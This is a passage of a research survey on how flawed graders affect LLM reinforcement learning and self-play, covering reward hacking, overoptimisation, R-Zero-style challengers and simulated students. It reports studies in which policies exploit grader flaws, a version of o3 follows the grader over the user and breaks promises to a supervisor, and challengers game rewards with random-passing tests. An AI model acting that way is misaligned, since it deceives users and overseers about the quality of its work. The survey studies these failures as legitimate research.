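Experiments with random errors mostly show slower learning. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no verdicts were reversed. When they reversed the verdicts on half the questions, J was 0 and the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts.

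The theory doesn't explain every result. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed verdicts, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' equations, such a penalty keeps the policy from reaching perfect accuracy. The policy settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so longer training might not close the gap.

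Scores can also rise when the rewards are meaningless. In a well-known result, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the training method amplifies a style of reasoning that Qwen already had. Another is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The cause is still in dispute, but a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a grader works.

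Errors the policy can learn to exploit do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in the grader for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because using the word brought too little advantage. The size of the drop depended on that advantage multiplied by how often the policy used the word before training.

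Graders with natural flaws gave similar results. In one of Gupta and Joshi's runs, the judge gave high scores to a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into that phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Flawed grading programs can have this effect too. A checker for logic puzzles tested only whether a model labelled the examples correctly, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. From about step 250, the checker's scores kept rising while true performance stalled.

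Wrong rejections are less dangerous, but policies adapt to them too. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. The answers were still right, so the change harmed only their form.

Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to learn. In one set of programming tasks, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. Mistakes in an answer key are worse. When the wrong entries were the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

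Whether a policy finds a learnable grader error depends on what it already produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait spreads from its covariance with reproductive success. The paper replaces reproductive success with reward. In a small simulated policy, the equation closely tracked the spread of a trait that was only correlated with good answers. The trait never spread if no output had it at the start, however strongly it was linked to reward.

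A real language model gives almost any output some small probability, so whether training finds a grader's mistake depends in practice on luck and on how long training runs. In a test with eight planted biases, policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. A 50-step pilot run would have revealed none of the eight.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

The standard early measurement of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022), which studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then optimised outputs against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring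 of several samples, and checked the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score went on rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from.

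The gain on this curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the derivative is zero and the gain equals β times d. A run that continues to d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance to the peak, loses everything it gained. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score doesn't show where the peak is, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality to know when to stop.

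*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed the general shape for methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies. The same formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for this exact equation. The policy can also overfit to the preference data itself, so removing the grader doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for the length of replies, a common superficial feature, didn't remove it either.

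Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Another limitation is that the gold model is only a stand-in, which a policy might also learn to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against judges with long chains of reasoning wrote outputs that also fooled the gold judge. Those policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a public creative writing test.

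The survey also shows that scores can rise while quality falls even when the grader is a fixed program with no learned parts, as happened with the logic-puzzle checker. Developers adopted graders that run code or match answers partly because they seemed hard to game, and one paper called exact matching unhackable. Grader mistakes don't always reduce quality, however. With the incomplete programming tests, scores were too high, but this didn't make the policy worse.

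### Generators that seek the grader's approval

In all of these cases the policy could have picked up its habit without any notion of a grader, because training reinforced a certain word and the word became more common. A capable model can also learn that something scores its outputs, work out what that grader probably rewards, and act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Under their definition, a high-scoring model is reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

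The researchers quote a simple example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model late in training. A user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones. In its written reasoning, the model decided to follow the grader instead of the user. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity. Such explicit reasoning is an unreliable measure of this behaviour because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

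Their experiment therefore changes the belief and watches the behaviour. It has three steps:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents say only what each party prefers and never describe how an AI behaves, so the model can't simply imitate them.
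3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents give the two parties opposite preferences so that a model can't please both. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code in the grader's preferred style might then have been trying to please users. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

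They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without safety training. For coding style, where neither option is better, on average over 14 tests, later versions followed the grader more often. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed little over the run. So training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

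The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. An earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time after the first set and 24% after the second. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. With both sets, the late version usually did what the documents said the grader rewards.

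The late version broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both talk so much about honesty. The upward trend in coding style also varied between tests. The results show that ordinary training for capability can produce this behaviour as a side effect, but they come from one run of one model without safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

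A generator that is merely better than its grader may instead try to solve the problem but make a mistake too subtle for the grader to catch, as GPT-4o did when it left out one case in the problem about primes. Telling it that the grader had different preferences wouldn't change its answer. A stronger grader would catch the mistake, and training could then correct it.

A stronger grader helps less when the generator seeks reward, because the generator will adapt to the new grader. It may then score as well as a generator that does what its developers intend. Their difference is visible only where the grader is wrong or absent, which is also where developers have the least information. Developers can't tell from accepted errors alone which kind of generator produced them, and one model can be both kinds.

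Reward-seeking may become more common as developers train models on a wider range of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

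Suppose a run's 10,000 updates are split evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets at most 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, and at most 10 if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, so it can get up to 10,000 updates in either case, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end even when it is very rare at the start.

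Neither result shows that this has happened in a real model. Variety also helps the strategy that developers want, since doing what the user asked works across environments too. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader's verdict differs from what the user wanted, so the prediction is a reason for developers who broaden their training to look for errors that many of their graders share.

### When an imperfect grader is good enough

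Some researchers conclude that graders needn't be very accurate, and some of the evidence supports them. Besides the results of Lv and colleagues, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts kept the best validation score within 2 points of a run with no reversals. A more accurate grader can also improve the trained model only slightly. One answer checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based tool, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but still trained better policies.

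Most of the favourable evidence, however, comes from randomly flipping verdicts, and a real grader's mistakes are rarely random. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model as the grader, training levelled off at a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter grader. The effect of artificial errors also depends on how they are introduced. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors can also harm abilities that the training did not target. In one experiment with a small Llama model, noisy rewards in mathematics cut its score on a science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

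In one study, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved a policy, and judges that were right 81% of the time or less left it worse than it started. This rough threshold can help identify judges that are too weak, but meeting it doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. The grader in the example with 1,000 outputs gives the right verdict on 89% of them at the start. If the hidden feature were ten times rarer, the grader would be right on about 90% of them but just as open to exploitation once the policy found the feature.

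The studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Frontier developers now train much larger models on that kind of work, and a more capable policy can produce more of the features that a flawed grader rewards. Evidence that small models tolerate random errors in mathematics is therefore a weak basis for predicting how those runs will go.

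Researchers also disagree about whether developers should try to improve precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, or J, which Rad and colleagues recommend. In the worked example, J falls from 0.6 for the weaker generator to 0.1 for the stronger one, but precision is 82% for both because the stronger generator makes fewer mistakes for the grader to miss. Precision is the right measure for someone who will use the accepted answers as they are. J is more informative for training because it measures how much better a correct attempt scores than a wrong one.

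Both numbers can change as the policy changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a more trusted score alongside the reward.

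## When the generator writes its own tasks

In most of the training runs so far, people or existing datasets supplied the tasks, and only the answers changed as the generator learned. In self-play the tasks change too, because a challenger keeps writing new ones for a solver. When the solver's most common answer serves as the answer key, the grader is only as good as the solver, but the challenger is rewarded for questions the solver can't answer consistently.

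### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities, is the baseline for several later systems. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger writes a batch of mathematics questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of the ten answers that match it.
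2. The challenger trains for five steps on the reward 1 − 2|p − 1/2|. This is 1 when half the answers match the pseudo-label and 0 when all of them do. A program also groups similarly worded questions and subtracts a penalty equal to the group's share of the batch.
3. The updated challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the pseudo-label.
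4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. Each attempt scores 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

The next round repeats this with the improved solver, so the challenger has to find harder questions to earn the same reward.

A target success rate of one half suits a training loop that learns only from differences in score, because scores vary most when half the attempts succeed. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the KL divergence between the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate and β is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2.

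In that result, however, p is the probability of success, whereas in R-Zero it is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The two are equal only if the most common answer is right.

Huang and colleagues intended the filter partly as a quality check. When fewer than three answers in ten agree, the question is often ambiguous or badly posed, and the pseudo-label is unreliable. The upper limit of seven removes questions that are too easy.

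### How a wrong label earns the top reward

Suppose the solver answers two questions ten times each. On question A, it gives the right answer five times and five different wrong answers once each. On question B, it gives the right answer four times, the same wrong answer five times and another wrong answer once.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 | 4 |
| Most common wrong answer | 1 | 5 |
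| Answers that match the pseudo-label | 5 | 5 |
| Challenger's reward before any repetition penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the filter | Yes | Yes |
| Pseudo-label | Right | Wrong |
| J of the resulting grader | 1 | −0.83 |

R-Zero treats these questions identically, but on question B the grader rejects every right answer and accepts five of the six wrong ones. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 1/6, so J (TPR + TNR − 1) is −5/6. If ten training attempts came out the same way, each attempt that gave the popular wrong answer would get a value of +1, and each right one would get −1.

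Training would then make the wrong answer more common. Once eight answers in ten agree on it, the question is above the filter's upper limit and drops out of the training set as if the solver had mastered it. *Co-rewarding*, an earlier paper cited in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), calls such cases "self-consistent illusions" because the model can't detect the error from its own answers.

Taking more votes makes this worse. If the solver has a 40% chance of giving the right answer to question B and a 50% chance of giving the popular wrong one, the wrong answer wins a vote of ten about 63% of the time and a vote of a hundred about 86% of the time, with ties broken at random. A larger vote identifies the solver's most likely answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is correct.

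The reward doesn't discourage the challenger from writing questions like B. A tempting wrong answer is one of the simplest ways to split the solver's votes, and the reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

### What happened over four rounds

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of first-round questions right but only 47% of third-round ones.

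GPT-4o also makes mistakes on hard mathematics, so these figures are approximate. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated the check on 500 questions, using Google's Gemini as the reference and three sizes of solver, and the labels were considerably worse. The table gives each model's average score on mathematics benchmarks and, below it, the percentage of its pseudo-labels that matched Gemini's answers.

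| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, score | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Correct labels | – | 70.6% | 53.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B model, score | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Correct labels | – | 69.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| 4B model, score | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Correct labels | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

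R-Zero left all three models scoring well above where they started, but most of the gain came in the first round. The 4B model gained 5.5 points in that round and 1.0 over the next two, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The smallest model peaked in the first round and the mid-sized one in the second.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the decline is a more general form of model collapse, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases. In the appendix, they argue against wrong labels outweighing right ones as the main cause, because the models share no threshold of label accuracy at which they stop improving. The 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%.

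That comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because it uses each model's best round. In the next round, when each model's scores first fell, 53.4% of the small model's labels and 42.2% of the large model's were correct. Still, label accuracy was almost the same for all three models in every round, yet they declined at different times, so something besides the share of wrong labels must have affected when they declined.

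The kind of labelling error could explain how the 4B model improved in a round when most of its labels were wrong. A question with a correct label has a J of 1. With a wrong label, J is minus the share of wrong answers that match it. If all the wrongly labelled questions were like question B, the average J would fall to zero when label accuracy dropped to 45%. If only half of the wrong answers matched the label, it would fall to zero at 33%. Label accuracy alone therefore can't predict when training will fail. Huang and colleagues don't report how the wrong answers were distributed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

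Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and only 32.6% of its labels were correct by the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

They also trained a 4B model without the filter. Its mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 47.35, and its general reasoning average fell from 31.15 to 26.69, barely above the untrained model's 26.34. The filter is clearly useful, but it removes both unreliable labels and questions of the wrong difficulty, so this experiment can't show which mattered. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average further, to 45.76, so repetitive questions may have harmed mathematics at least as much as the questions that the filter removes.

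### How a challenger can earn its reward without teaching anything

Correct labels wouldn't solve every problem with this loop. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, studied a system in which software tests replace votes. One 32-billion-parameter model from Meta acts as both challenger and solver. As challenger, it explores a real code repository, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. As solver, it sees the tests that the challenger removed and has to make them pass again.

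Programs check that each bug is genuine. For example, tests that passed before must fail afterwards, and every file the challenger changed must contribute to a failure. A bug that fails these checks earns −1. For other bugs, the reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is −0.8 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise

r = 1 − 1.8s.

This reward is highest for bugs that the solver can fix, but only rarely. The challenger can't aim for an arbitrarily small solve rate, because the system measures s from only eight attempts. If the true solve rate is q, all eight fail with probability (1 − q)⁸, and the challenger then gets −0.8 instead of a reward close to 1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, its reward is

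R(q) = 1 − 1.8q − 1.8(1 − q)⁸.

Wei, Sun and colleagues put the best target solve rate at around 0.2. This formula peaks at about 0.26, but the curve is flat there, so a solve rate of 0.2 scores 0.34 compared with a maximum of 0.37. The best target also depends on the number of attempts, and would be about 0.06 with 64 attempts instead of eight.

A challenger would earn the maximum reward indefinitely if it could hold the solve rate at the optimal value regardless of what the solver did. If the challenger may write tests, it can do this with a test that ignores the code and passes at random about a quarter of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result on the same code doesn't prevent this. The test can calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only for certain numbers, so each new repair still passes or fails by chance. If the rules require the original code to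 pass, the test can include an exception for it.

Fixing the tests in advance doesn't entirely stop the challenger from setting tasks the solver can't learn from. The challenger could plant a random failure in the program itself and then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

Wei, Sun and colleagues call this a dominant challenger, though they note that it isn't strictly dominant because the solver could still make the code worse. They present it as a theoretical possibility. Even an extremely capable challenger might never find such a strategy if it were unaware of its own training setup. But that lack of awareness isn't a reliable safeguard, because training can teach a model to act on what its grader rewards, as the experiments with o3 showed.

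A challenger with fewer options can still raise difficulty along one narrow line. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the challenger can keep adding digits. It can also chain tasks that the solver usually gets right. A chain of 13 tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, has a solve rate of about 25%. If the solver improves to 95% per task, a chain of 27 brings the rate back to 25%. Every question is valid and has a correct answer, and the solve rate stays on target, but the solver gets only longer versions of the same work. Wei, Sun and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision challenger and note that it could also arise in Absolute Zero, a self-play system that checks answers by executing code.

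More self-play could bring the challenger closer to strategies that teach the solver nothing, whereas in a game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it generally produces stronger play. Wei, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend basing the challenger's tasks on large and varied real material, and stopping its training before it moves far from its original instructions.

### Targeting difficulty adds little

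Their experiments also cast doubt on how much the solve rate contributes. The full system gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and throughout training it outperformed a model that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. The system did almost as well when Wei, Sun and colleagues gave the challenger a simpler reward that ignored the solver's success: 1 for a bug that passed the checks and −1 for one that didn't.

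They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy and contains too little information about what makes a bug hard. With eight attempts and a true solve rate of 0.25, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 0.15, so chance alone can put it anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The challenger also can't learn much from a single number about what to change.

The instructions to the challenger had a clearer effect. When told only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes to the project worked best. The solver also did worse when it trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs than when the challenger kept learning and writing new bugs alongside it.

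Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested R-Zero's difficulty target by putting it into Absolute Zero, whose original reward favours harder but still solvable tasks. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system.

That conclusion may be too strong, since they tested only one other framework and two small models. Huang and colleagues found that training the challenger raised the 4B solver's mathematics average by more than 4 points over using an untrained one. But their reward also penalises repetition, so the improvement may not come from the 50% target.

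A target can also become harder to hit during training. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training method quickly made the solver almost deterministic. Solve rates then bunched at 0 and 1, which left the question writer few examples of intermediate difficulty to learn from. Another method kept the solver's answers varied and avoided this.

If a solver practically never produces the right answer to a question, choosing the difficulty of its training questions more carefully won't change that. Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's trained models with their base models by allowing many attempts at each problem. Self-play improved the chance of success within a few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models did at least as well. The training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find.

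### Keeping the questions varied

Some of what Wei, Sun and colleagues describe in theory already happens in a milder form in R-Zero. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. This diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs.

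The questions also became harder, as R-Zero's designers wanted, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer questions rather than deeper reasoning, and call it reward hacking. A difficulty reward can't distinguish length from depth, because the solver's vote splits the same way whether a question is hard because its story is long or because it needs a mathematical idea the solver lacks.

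The R-Few system shows the challenger up to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a pool of 1% (about 2,300) or 5% of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection from the web. Sometimes the challenger sees no examples, which leaves it room to explore. With this guidance, question length and variety stayed roughly constant while difficulty still increased.

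In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve variety without human examples. They found that R-Zero's repetition penalty kept falling, as it would if variety were growing, while repetition increased. The penalty compares wording within a single batch, so a challenger can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story around the same calculation, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

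R-Diverse closes both gaps. It keeps a memory of past questions and penalises a new question for being too similar to any single earlier one or to the whole collection on average. To compare the underlying reasoning, it has another model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, then measures the similarity between programs. To keep the solver from forgetting, about 30% of its training data consists of questions from earlier rounds.

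After five rounds of R-Diverse, the 4B model's mathematics average was 52.59. R-Zero peaked at 49.07 in the same comparison and fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to the base model's 42.58. R-Diverse reached 49.62 without the memory and 50.50 without the comparison of solution programs.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of new questions that repeated an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. More than half of R-Diverse's new questions were still repeats, so the improvement doesn't require anything close to full variety.

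These results support Huang and colleagues' view that wrong labels weren't the only cause of the decline, because R-Diverse kept improving for longer while still using majority votes as its answer key. Its penalties don't favour questions with correct labels over those with wrong ones. The memory also stores old pseudo-labels with the questions, so a mistake from the first round can return in the fifth. More variety may indirectly limit the damage from wrong labels by making the solver less likely to practise the same mistake on hundreds of similar questions, but Li and colleagues didn't measure label accuracy, so their results can't confirm this.

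### Getting more of the labels right

In R-Few, the solver trains on the human examples and their answers, which get extra weight, as well as on the challenger's questions. Labels for the challenger's questions still come from a majority vote, so the human data adds a trusted source of reward but doesn't correct errors in the vote.

| Average over nine benchmarks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
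| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, the 8B model matched a model trained on all of it, but the 4B model remained well behind. Yu and colleagues don't compare R-Few with a model trained only on the same small pool of human examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better questions and how much from correct answers to learn from.

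Human answers can also help after self-play. Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero's 4B model on a labelled set of mathematics problems, and it scored 2.35 points higher than the base model trained on the same set. Self-play had apparently prepared the model for this training even though many of the self-play labels were wrong.

The most direct attempt to remove wrong labels without outside answers is a stricter vote. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, a system that draws 12 answers per question. Like R-Zero, it requires an intermediate level of agreement, between 25% and 75%. It also requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up.

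The extra rule discards question B, on which the wrong answer leads by only five votes to four. It would also discard a question on which the right answer leads five to four, so some correct labels are lost. And it still accepts a wrong answer with a clear lead. If six of the 12 answers share one error, three are right, and the other three are each wrong in a different way, then the most common wrong answer has half the votes and twice as many as the right one, so the question passes with a wrong label.

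DiagEvo also changes what the challenger asks. After each round, a separate 4B model compares solver attempts that disagree with the pseudo-label with ones that agree, and records the earliest difference in reasoning as the cause of the error. The challenger then writes new questions that test for that cause. In one case, the recorded cause was a failure to check solutions after algebraic manipulation. A later question asked for the sum of all solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An early version of the solver accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. A later version substituted them back into the equation, rejected −2 and answered 3.

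Wei, Ding and colleagues checked the solver's majority votes against human-verified answers, a better standard than GPT-4o alone. Without the memory of errors or the stricter vote, the accuracy of the 8B model's votes fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, much as in R-Zero. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with the memory reached 72%, and one trained with both additions reached 75%.

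Most of that gain therefore came from the memory. The last 3 points are six questions out of 200, which is weak evidence that the stricter vote improves labels, though the vote did raise the mathematics average by 1.4 points. The complete system reached 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero. It improved for five rounds, then slipped to 71.4 by the seventh. Without the memory, the score peaked at 69.5 in the third round, so DiagEvo delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

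The memory also depends on the votes. If a pseudo-label is wrong, the diagnosing model can record the sound reasoning in a correct attempt as an error to be trained away. The system also stops targeting an error once average agreement on the relevant questions reaches 70%, whether or not the agreed answers are right. Wei, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most of the solver's answers can pass their filter.

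*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about computer-generated videos. The program that draws each video also calculates the correct answer. For a video of a shell game, two of the model's eight answers were correct, but a majority vote among the eight chose a wrong one.

If all eight answers had been the same wrong option, R-Zero's upper limit on agreement would have excluded the question as too easy, but a filter that uses high agreement as a sign of correctness would have accepted it with the highest confidence. No vote threshold can separate a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking each answer from the program that made the video.

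## Simulated students and the scoring of educational material

A program that draws a video can also supply the right answer to a question about it, but no program can supply the answer that a particular 12-year-old would give. When a language model simulates that child, there is often no record of the child's own answer to compare with the model's.

Researchers use simulated students because recruiting real ones takes time and money, and trying out an unproven lesson on children raises ethical problems. Yuan and colleagues describe several uses: trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, real pupils learn by explaining a topic to a simulated novice, researchers generate artificial records of answers and mistakes, and test developers try out questions before any pupil sees them. When a simulated student tries out a question or responds to an AI tutor, it is both a generator and a grader,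 because its answers are used as the score.

That score is right only if the model performs below its own ability. If 30% of pupils can solve a problem and the model that plays them always solves it, the problem looks easy. If a lesson explains nothing and the model still answers correctly afterwards, the lesson looks effective. Unlike most of the graders in earlier sections, which failed on work that was too hard for them, a simulated student fails when the material is too easy for it.

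### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues argue that the competence paradox arises because a language model playing a novice can still use the expert's method, which a real novice doesn't know, and has been trained to correct itself and be helpful. The model's mistakes tend to look like expert reasoning with a slip added, while a real pupil's mistakes often come from a stable false belief.

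Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for simulating a pupil with a gap in knowledge, such as one who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms and so gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. The model must make the mistake wherever it applies, so it must answer 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. Its errors and explanations must follow from the gap and stay the same through a long conversation, so it can't defend 2/5 by mentioning common denominators. Outside the gap, it must work at the pupil's usual level, which might mean multiplying fractions correctly but not using algebra the pupil hasn't studied.

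They propose that developers publish an "epistemic state specification" for every simulated student. It covers what the student knows and can use at a given moment, where its systematic errors come from, and whether and how teaching changes either of these. A label from E0 to E4 summarises the specification. At E0 the developers specify nothing. An E1 student's knowledge or errors are fixed, while an E2 student's knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as its place in the course. At E3 an explicit model of misconceptions produces the errors. At E4 the developers have used data from real learners to fit both the student's state and how it changes.

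The rule for change matters most when the student scores a tutor. For the pupil above, the rule might be that the mistake disappears after two worked examples with a diagram, but not after a bare "that's wrong". Without such a rule, nothing defines how the student should respond to a lesson, and the tutor's score depends on whatever the model happens to do. The proposal is an argument with no experiment to support it. A model may also fail to follow its specification.

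### Estimating how hard a question is

Test developers normally measure a question's difficulty by giving it to real test takers. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models could replace this step. They used 4,183 questions whose difficulty was already known from real students: 667 from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and the rest from the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Twenty-one models estimated each question's difficulty with the correct answer in view, then answered the questions without it.

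The estimates had an average Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulties, ranging from 0.41 for SAT mathematics down to 0.13 for medicine. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, which limits how much pooling their estimates can help. In SAT mathematics, averaging the best models' estimates raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it again.

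For the second task, the researchers treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a standard model of test results,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the test taker and β is the difficulty of the question. The fitted difficulties matched the human ones poorly, with correlations from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were ones that more than 90% of the models got right. A class like this can barely rank such questions, since nearly every member answers all of them correctly.

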